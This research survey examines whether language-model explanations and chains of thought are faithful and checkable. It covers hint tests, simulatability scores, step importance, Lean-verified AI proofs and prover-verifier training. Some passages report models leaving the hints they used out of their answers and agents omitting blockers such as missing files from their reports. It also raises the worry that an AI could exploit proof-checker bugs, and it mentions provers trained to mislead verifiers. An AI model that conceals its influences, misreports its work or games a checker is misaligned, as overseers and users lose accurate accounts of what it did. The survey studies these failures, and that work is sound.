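The second and third classifiers disagree most about the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the second classifier counted the reasoning as faithful and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't. The reverse happened twice. A chain of thought may mention that a professor favours B and then give apparently independent grounds for B, without presenting the hint as a reason. The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 by the second classifier and seventh by the third.

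Young doesn't name a correct classifier, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting any mention is enough for someone scanning thousands of chains of thought for signs of a leaked answer key, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter standard. Comparing the 39% with the 74.8% is of little use either way, because the two studies also used different prompts and different versions of the model.

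Users who can't see the chain of thought have only the visible answer to go by. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, while in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. The gap was extreme for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with hint words in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its 819 answers. A word search misses paraphrases, and it can count words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" that easily occur for other reasons. But the word list alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided gap, so a user who reads only the answer will miss most of the influences that the chain of thought mentions.

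Hint tests check only one cause of an answer, the hint the researchers planted, and no classifier can fix that limit. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's influence may still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hint tests also stop working when hints no longer change models' answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem, and cites the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admitted that it had no viable dedicated test for faithful reasoning. The paper instead starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should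 mention age.

The researchers give a second model a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and the second model predicts how the first will answer the similar one. It then predicts again, this time with the first model's explanation as well. Finally, the researchers ask the first model the similar question and check which predictions were right.

Let $a_0$ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ its accuracy with them. The obvious measure is the gain, $a_1 - a_0$. But a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one that is right half the time can gain 50. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

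$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0} = 1 - \frac{1 - a_1}{1 - a_0}$$

The second form is easier to interpret. Since $1 - a_0$ and $1 - a_1$ are the predictor's error rates, NSG is the share of its errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, errors fall from 30 to 22 per 100 predictions, so NSG is 8/30, or about 27%. A value of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, zero means they don't help, and a negative value means they mislead. When $a_0$ is high, small errors in $a_1$ change NSG a lot. If $a_0$ is 95%, an error of one percentage point in $a_1$ changes NSG by 20 points.

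The results of this test depend heavily on which similar questions researchers choose. If the questions are too far from the original, even a perfectly faithful explanation won't contain the knowledge the predictor needs. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by giving both weights, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. If researchers instead insert random words or let a language model edit the question, they may create impossible cases, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues took real records from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and paired records that differed in at most two features (they built the moral dilemmas separately). This produced 7,000 pairs with yes-or-no style answers.

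The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Among the small open models, larger ones tended to give better explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

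Even ideal explanations wouldn't bring these figures to 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations. So inconsistency accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than any other sensible explanation would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

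Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over those borrowed from other models. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so the borrowed ones gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit. In the other families the share was even higher. Borrowed explanations still have value, since two models that give the same answer may well use the same criteria, and an explanation of one is then roughly true of the other. But most of the gain would exist even if models had no special knowledge of themselves.

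Some explanations also do harm, which the average doesn't show. For 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the similar case wrong. The rate was highest for the smallest models and around 7% for leading commercial models. In one such case, GPT-5.2 justified a choice in a moral dilemma with a principle of inaction, then reversed the choice when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

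### When the predictor is a person

All these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a variation on the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the variation, then saw its explanation of the first answer and predicted again.

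Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5% by the formula above. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that increase may come from seeing the item a second time, but it is far out of proportion to the improvement in accuracy. Participants' written reasons show where explanations helped. If the text stated a criterion that also covered the variation, people applied it and were usually right. If the variation changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, they didn't know what to predict. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read that mail carriers' work is safer than some other jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

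The two studies can't be compared directly, because GPT-4 is much older than the models that Mayne and colleagues tested, and general-knowledge questions are unlike patient records. But Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, and the explanations helped them far more than they helped people, raising accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong predictor and 30 for a weak one. On the items that people had also judged, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, in a task with two possible answers. A high NSG from AI predictors is therefore good evidence that an explanation contains information about the model, but poor evidence that a person would extract it. With human predictors, the test measures faithfulness and understandability together, so a low score could result from a lack of either.

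### Which steps of the reasoning matter

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and readers naturally assume that the steps that look important led to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered. They cut off a model's reasoning just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original run. They then repeated this with the step included.

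In symbols, let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text $s$. The importance of the next step $a$ is the change that it makes to this probability:

$$A(s, a) = V(s \circ a) - V(s)$$

where $s \circ a$ is the text with the step added. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, calls this quantity the advantage of the step.

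Two steps in a model's solution to a competition geometry problem show why this is worth measuring. Both read like routine self-checking. In one, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which made no difference to the probability of the final answer. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, or from roughly 26 in 50 continuations to 47 in 50.

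With fifty continuations, the estimated probability is typically off by about 7 percentage points when the true probability is one half. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps with similar values, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had shifted the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in one set of solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

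Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the consequential steps from the text alone. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models ranked highest were consequential, which is close to the achievable maximum. In correct solutions, the figure was 8% to 16%, when about 72% was achievable. Part of the difference may be that the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

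A step with zero importance in this sense can still be necessary. If a model always works out a subexpression correctly, that step never changes the odds, although the answer depends on it. The measure finds turning points but can miss other steps the answer depends on. The reasoning studied also came from small models solving mathematics problems. Within those limits, the result gives reason to doubt that someone can find the sentence where the model "realised" the answer just by reading a clear chain of thought.

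The same method can show when no step in a chain of thought affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral judgements to make, with and without a hint about the answer. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that affected the answer, compared with 15% with the hint. The hint had largely determined the answer before the model wrote anything. A chain of thought that mentioned the hint would pass the hint test even if none of its sentences, including the one mentioning the hint, affected the answer.

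Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this kind of idle text. At each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with whether the written text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the model was still writing out deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed the models' accuracy.

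The 61.9% figure undermines only the belief that the model is still working out its answer as it writes the text. It is not a faithfulness score. A person who sees the answer at once and then writes out a proof would do badly on this measure, even though the proof might be a fair account of why the answer is right.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning written with it is valid or faithful either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of that invalid reasoning contained no errors of arithmetic or form. They also trained a model on solutions that belonged to different problems. It learned to write solutions about the wrong quantities,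 yet it correctly answered 82% of problems that were no harder than those in its training. The researchers note that they measured validity, not faithfulness, but a calculation about a different problem can hardly be a record of how the model solved this one.

### What an unfaithful explanation is still worth

Mayne and colleagues conclude that language models' explanations are imperfect but too informative to discard. Someone who thinks readers need explanations for a different purpose could accept the same numbers and conclude that the explanations are unreliable and that people should ignore them.

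In an invented example, an examiner reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it used a leaked answer key. The model uses the key in 10 of every 100 tests, and its reasoning never mentions the key when the model didn't use it. If the reasoning mentions the key in 70% of the cases where the model used it, about the average rate that Claude Sonnet 4 found in the 12 open models, the examiner catches seven of the ten. The other three are among the 93 tests where the reasoning doesn't mention the key, so in those tests the probability that the model used it falls from 10% to about 3%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, the probability falls only to about 8%.

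A mention is thus strong evidence whatever the rate of acknowledgement, while the absence of one is weak evidence that gets weaker as that rate drops. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, a chain of thought with no mention would lower the examiner's probability only from 10% to 9.8%. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for models that have an incentive to misreport their reasons.

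Like an engineer looking for bugs, the examiner can look at many cases and test the suspicious ones further, but the loan applicant has only her one letter. In the example where explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 78%, 22 predictions in 100 are still wrong, and the text doesn't show which ones. The optimistic reading therefore offers her little unless someone can say how faithful such letters are for cases like hers. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for this kind of local guarantee, and the gap between diabetes and moral dilemmas suggests that an average over all subjects would not be enough.

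### Omissions in reports of finished work

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and then report on it. Such a report is an explanation of the result, and it can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a company's sales for the year from 12 monthly files, and the March file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and describes its method accurately but doesn't mention the missing file, the user will think the total covers the whole year.

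OpenAI found omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

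The title is stronger than the finding requires, because an omission misleads the user whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to deceive. The omission also resembles the result of a hint test, since the account leaves out something that affected the outcome. But an obstacle is easier to investigate than a reason. A user who suspects a gap can look for the March file or read the agent's log, but can't look up why a model preferred B to C. These omissions also seem easier to reduce. OpenAI substantially cut their number by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so in many of these cases the models could evidently report the obstacle when told to.

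## Verifiability: whether a reader can check the answer

A user who discovers that the March file is missing learns that the total is wrong, even without knowing why the agent didn't report the gap. People who consult an AI system often want to know whether its answer is right, and an explanation is verifiable to the extent that it lets them find out.

The bank's sentence about $14,000 was faithful but not verifiable. A reader can check a solution to an equation even if it isn't faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer by intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. The justification isn't how they found the answer, but if someone else can check it, that person can still tell whether the answer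 is right.

### When an explanation can improve a decision

Fok and Weld wanted to know why experiments with AI explanations so often disappoint. Many researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld's argument for why this is rare has four steps:

1. To do better than both the AI and herself, a person must accept the AI's answers more readily when they are right than when they are wrong.
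2. An explanation helps her do this only if it contains evidence about whether this particular answer is correct, and if checking the evidence is easier than solving the problem from scratch.
3. Most explanations describe what influenced the model, which is rarely evidence about the answer.
4. For many tasks, no explanation could contain such evidence, because the correct answer isn't settled by anything the person or the AI can see.

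Some algebra supports the first step. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $p$ the person's accuracy when she works alone, and assume that she does equally well on the questions the AI gets wrong. She accepts the AI's correct answers with probability $t$ and its wrong answers with probability $f$, and works out the rest herself. Together they are right with probability

$$a\,t + a(1-t)\,p + (1-a)(1-f)\,p.$$

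If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, then $t$ and $f$ share a value $r$, and the formula reduces to $ra + (1-r)p$. This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and hers, so it can't be higher than both. If she can tell perfectly when the AI is right, then $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, and the result is $a + (1-a)p$. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she can recognise its correct answers, the two reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

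Explanations aren't the only way to make $t$ larger than $f$. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who override automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there. An explanation is useful only if it adds to what the person can already tell from the case.

A path drawn through a maze is an example of a checkable explanation. Suppose a person has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers yes, she must either trust it or search the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, and she needs to search the maze only if the drawn path fails.

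Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate, the computer science term for evidence that makes a solution quick to check. Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Twenty points have $3^{20}$ possible colourings, about 3.5 billion, and trying one per second would take 110 years. But a reader can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. This problem is NP-complete, one of a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

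Certificates have limits, even in mazes. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists, and an AI that says there is no path has nothing to draw. A drawn path can also be much less useful if the question changes slightly. If a maze has three exits and the person must say which is nearest, she would learn little about the others from a path to one of them. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would be enough. But she could confirm only that each path is open and compare their lengths, so she would have to trust the AI that no shorter path to any exit exists.

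Whether a reader can check an answer also depends on what the reader knows. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how groups solve problems. On puzzles and mathematical problems, only one member of a group needs to have the right answer, as long as that person can demonstrate it to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

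### The evidence for Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld compared their argument with published experiments. Their table has 29 rows from 25 papers, one for each combination of study and task. They looked for complementary performance, which means that people and AI together do better than either alone. There was none in 21 rows, including the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In three more rows there was, but it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The other five rows clearly show complementary performance, on trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions for which a language model gave its reasons interactively. Fok and Weld classify the explanations in these five rows as checkable and those in the other 24 as not.

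This match is suspiciously perfect. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, since five labels placed at random would match the five successes exactly once in 118,755 attempts. But Fok and Weld already knew the results of the published studies they classified, and they don't say how they decided. Some of their decisions could have gone the other way. They class written reasons for answers to logical reasoning questions as uncheckable, although a reader can check a logical argument more easily than most other arguments. They also class written reasons for answers about long documents as uncheckable in one study and checkable in another, where the reasons were interactive.

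If the logic study counted as checkable, one of six checkable explanations would lack a clear success. If the two interactive studies counted as uncheckable, two of 26 uncheckable explanations would have a clear success. The pattern would still hold after either change, but with exceptions. A better test would have people classify the explanations without knowing the results. Even that wouldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task, because the successful studies mostly involve answering questions and the unsuccessful ones mostly involve predictions or classifications, such as predicting who will reoffend. The table therefore can't show whether a better explanation would have helped with those tasks.

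Fok and Weld doubt that an explanation would let a loan officer check a bank's credit score. Two applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults. The officer couldn't predict who will repay from any explanation of their scores, because the difference isn't in the records. For such cases, Fok and Weld suggest judging the officer by his strategy. He is right to rely on the model if it can be expected to do better than he would, even if a particular borrower defaults. To apply this standard, the officer needs the model's track record much more than an explanation of one score.

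An explanation can expose a mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a spot outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld think such clues rarely improve decisions. Wrong answers often come with credible reasons, and a bad reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The doctor still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

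Fok and Weld's argument applies only to people deciding individual cases. They exclude developers and auditors, who may learn a lot from an explanation that doesn't help anyone check a particular answer.

### A score for verifiability

Researchers can measure verifiability by asking readers whether an answer is correct, but simply counting the right verdicts is misleading. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, without reading any of the justifications. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called balanced verifiability to correct for this.

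A rater, who may be a person or a language model, first judges an answer without any justification. A rater then judges it with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four cells according to whether the answer is correct and whether the first verdict was right:

| | First verdict right | First verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | True positive (TP): accepted | False negative (FN): rejected |
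| Answer incorrect | True negative (TN): rejected | False positive (FP): accepted |

For each cell, they calculate the share of answers on which the verdict with the justification is right. The score is the average of these four shares:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}}\bigr)$$

A reader who accepts every answer is right about all the correct ones and wrong about all the incorrect ones, so the four shares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.5. A reader who rejects every answer also scores 0.5. A reader who never changes her verdict after reading the justification gets the same score, because her second verdict is right in the two cells where her first was right and wrong in the other two.

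Zhu and colleagues compared human and machine raters in a study with 19 university students. The students first had to pass a test on judging AI solutions to mathematics problems. The main study used 40 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, and was not allowed to use paper or a calculator. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

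The gap is too small to show that justifications do harm. With 152 verdicts in each condition, it amounts to about four verdicts. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for readers who can judge most of the answers without help.

The three language models that served as raters benefited more. When they had to judge an answer immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time without the justification and 84.8% of the time with it. Letting them write notes first helped about as much, raising their accuracy without the justification to 85.0%.

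For the rest of the research, Zhu and colleagues used only language models as raters. The models could write notes when judging an answer alone, but not when judging it with a justification, because these settings came closest to the students' verdicts. Cohen's kappa for the agreement between models and students was about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which researchers usually call moderate, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as high. The results below therefore describe what fairly small language models can check, and people might do better or worse.

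### More accurate models and harder-to-spot errors

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through training to see whether justifications become easier to check as models improve. The table shows the results for one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The last two columns average the two cells for incorrect answers and the two for correct ones.

| Stage of training | Model's accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Right verdicts on incorrect answers | Right verdicts on correct answers |
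|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Trained on example answers | 65.9% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 82.2% | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training leaves verifiability unchanged or makes it worse, but their detailed figures support this only for the stages after the training on example answers. From that point to the released model, the score changed by less than 0.05. Over the whole of training, it rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four sets of questions. In the table, the early gain comes entirely from correct answers, which became easier to recognise. Incorrect answers became harder to catch, mostly during the training on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes every answer more fluent and so removes clues that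 had helped to identify the wrong ones.

They also compared seven models from different developers, and the more accurate ones often had lower scores. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B was right 77.9% of the time and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.569. On MMLU, a set of academic knowledge questions, OLMo2-7B was right 56.3% of the time and scored 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 83.3% of the time and scored 0.563. When raters saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications on MMLU, they accepted almost three-quarters of the wrong answers they had rejected before seeing the justifications. Some of this change may be because the raters couldn't write notes the second time.

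The figures for the strongest models on the mathematics problems are not very reliable, because they depend on few wrong answers. Each set had 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% right on MATH500, a set of competition problems, so about three wrong answers determined half of its score. The MMLU result is more reliable because DeepSeek-V3 gave about 33 wrong answers. MATH500 also had an exception, Llama4-Maverick, which got 90.3% right and had the highest score of all seven models.

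The questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, so a small rater may be unable to catch the error however honestly the model writes. Researchers would need to compare wrong answers to the same questions to separate the difficulty of the question from the quality of the writing. Sorting answers by the first verdict only partly separates the two.

A model can have a low score and still leave its users with fewer wrong answers. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B was wrong on 22.1% of questions, and raters who read its justifications missed between a quarter and two-fifths of those errors, so they accepted wrong answers on roughly 5% to 9% of all questions. They missed a far larger share of DeepSeek-V3's errors, but it made so few that they accepted wrong answers on only 3% to 4% of questions. On MMLU, the same calculation shows no clear advantage for the stronger model. So a person may be better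 off using the more accurate model, as long as she doesn't expect to notice when it is wrong.

### Citations

A citation can make an answer easier to check because it points to evidence that the AI system didn't write. To use the citation, the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it supports the claim and whether to believe the source. If the answer quotes the passage, she can skip the search, but she still has to confirm the quotation is genuine.

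Two examples from Fok and Weld show when highlighted text lets a reader check an answer. In the first, a program gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source. In the second, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted sentence is enough to check Einstein's birthplace, but a reader would have to read the whole review to check its verdict. Similarly, one cited trial can show that a drug worked in that trial, but not that it worked in most trials.

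A long answer may also have too many citations to check. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a citation, and two of the sources don't support their claims. A reader who picks five citations at random and checks them carefully has only a 45% chance of finding a bad one. Zhu and colleagues point out that factual justifications break down into separate claims, each of which needs checking. They found that rewording the justifications didn't reliably help raters, but adding fact-checks from a stronger model did.

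A genuine source can support less than the reader thinks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, 290 of the results came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees a paper and Lean code side by side could easily assume that it does.

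### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it.

Computer-checked proofs used to be much shorter. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took some 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines. A person could read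 that version in about five weeks, but missing one error would make the effort worthless, and a computer is much better at this kind of checking.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original proof as correct the day after its release. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certification gives four grounds: the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. A reader who accepts the proof relies on all four.

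A computer can't check whether the statement is the right one, because a person has to judge whether the code means what mathematicians mean. The Xena post shows how easily the statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean compiles the false statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

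For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's statement says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. The condition $s \ne 1$ looks unnecessary, since the zeta function has no value at 1. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the construction that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) happens to give about −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, recounts that Loeffler first announced it without this condition, and that two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false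 for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers.

A person has to read about 20 lines, including four related theorems that the release also proves, and trust Mathlib's definitions of the terms in them. Experts had examined the main statement long before the proof existed. Other statements are much harder to check this way. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions need checking, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

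Computers can check the other three grounds. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Two independent programs confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib, so the reader doesn't have to check whether it is a weaker theorem with a similar name. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that added its own axioms could assume what it was supposed to prove.

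The checking software could still contain a mistake. Lean's kernel is the small program that decides whether to accept each proof, and people found several bugs in it and in similar checkers in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Several checkers by different programmers accepted the Riemann proof, and they are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

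Most readers can't run these checks on their own computers. Sutherland's full procedure needs about 100 GB of memory. Con-leche alone needs about 50 GB, and took less than four minutes on a powerful machine. Everyone else has to rely on the people who ran the checks. Sutherland, at MIT, and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both ran them using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI from the company that produced the proof helped to check it. But the verdicts came from the checking programs, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published their logs and instructions, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work without Claude.

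The theorem would still be true even if the Lean code were a completely unfaithful record of how Claude found the proof. This case best supports Fok and Weld's view that a reader doesn't need a faithful explanation to check one answer.

The checks also don't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 version, which is 265 pages long, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician who reads it all can see how the hypothesis depends on those thirteen statements, but still has to rely on the Lean code for the statements themselves.

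## Training models to write reasoning that people can check

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but most answers from a language model come with ordinary prose that a person has to read. Developers could train models to write prose that is easier to check. Standard training doesn't do this and sometimes makes the prose harder to check.

### When only the answer counts

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the right one and gives a reward if they match. The text before the answer doesn't affect the reward, so a page of repetition gets the same reward as a clear derivation if both end in the right answer.

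A model's written reasoning can deteriorate during training for two reasons. Nothing in the training keeps the reasoning complete if it doesn't help the model reach the answer. Even when it does help, it only has to be usable by the model, which can skip steps that a reader may need.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks after training. On one task, rearranging a matrix, the model's reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. On tasks where the reasoning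 after training was vague and barely influenced the answer, a model trained to answer without reasoning did at least as well on average.

A few good examples largely fixed this problem. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations that a stronger model had written as if for a student. At the end of training, less than 10% of the reasoning was sufficient without these examples, compared with about 45% to 50% with two to eight examples and about 75% with 512. The larger sets of examples also raised accuracy. Adding a reward for sufficiency, without any examples, also helped and didn't reduce accuracy. But clear reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can also be sufficient, so sufficiency isn't the same as verifiability.

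The problem also occurs in very large models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters and found that the plain method gave badly structured, repetitive reasoning. One cause was that their first stage of training summed the learning signal over every word or part of a word, so long correct solutions counted for more than short ones. They then sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut passages it rated as redundant, and retrained the original model on the results. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. They then trained the model further, and a language model judged its reasoning easier to follow than that of four rival models, but they didn't have people rate it.

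### The prover-verifier game

Most work on this problem starts from an experiment at OpenAI by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They call their goal legibility, but they measure verifiability. They used a small language model, the verifier, in place of a human checker, and trained a much larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier can judge.

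Two properties define success. Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to mislead it. If $v(x, z)$ is 1 when the verifier accepts solution $z$ to problem $x$ and 0 when it rejects it, then the helpful prover $h$ and any misleading prover $s$ must satisfy

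$$\text{completeness: } h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1 \text{ for every } x,$$

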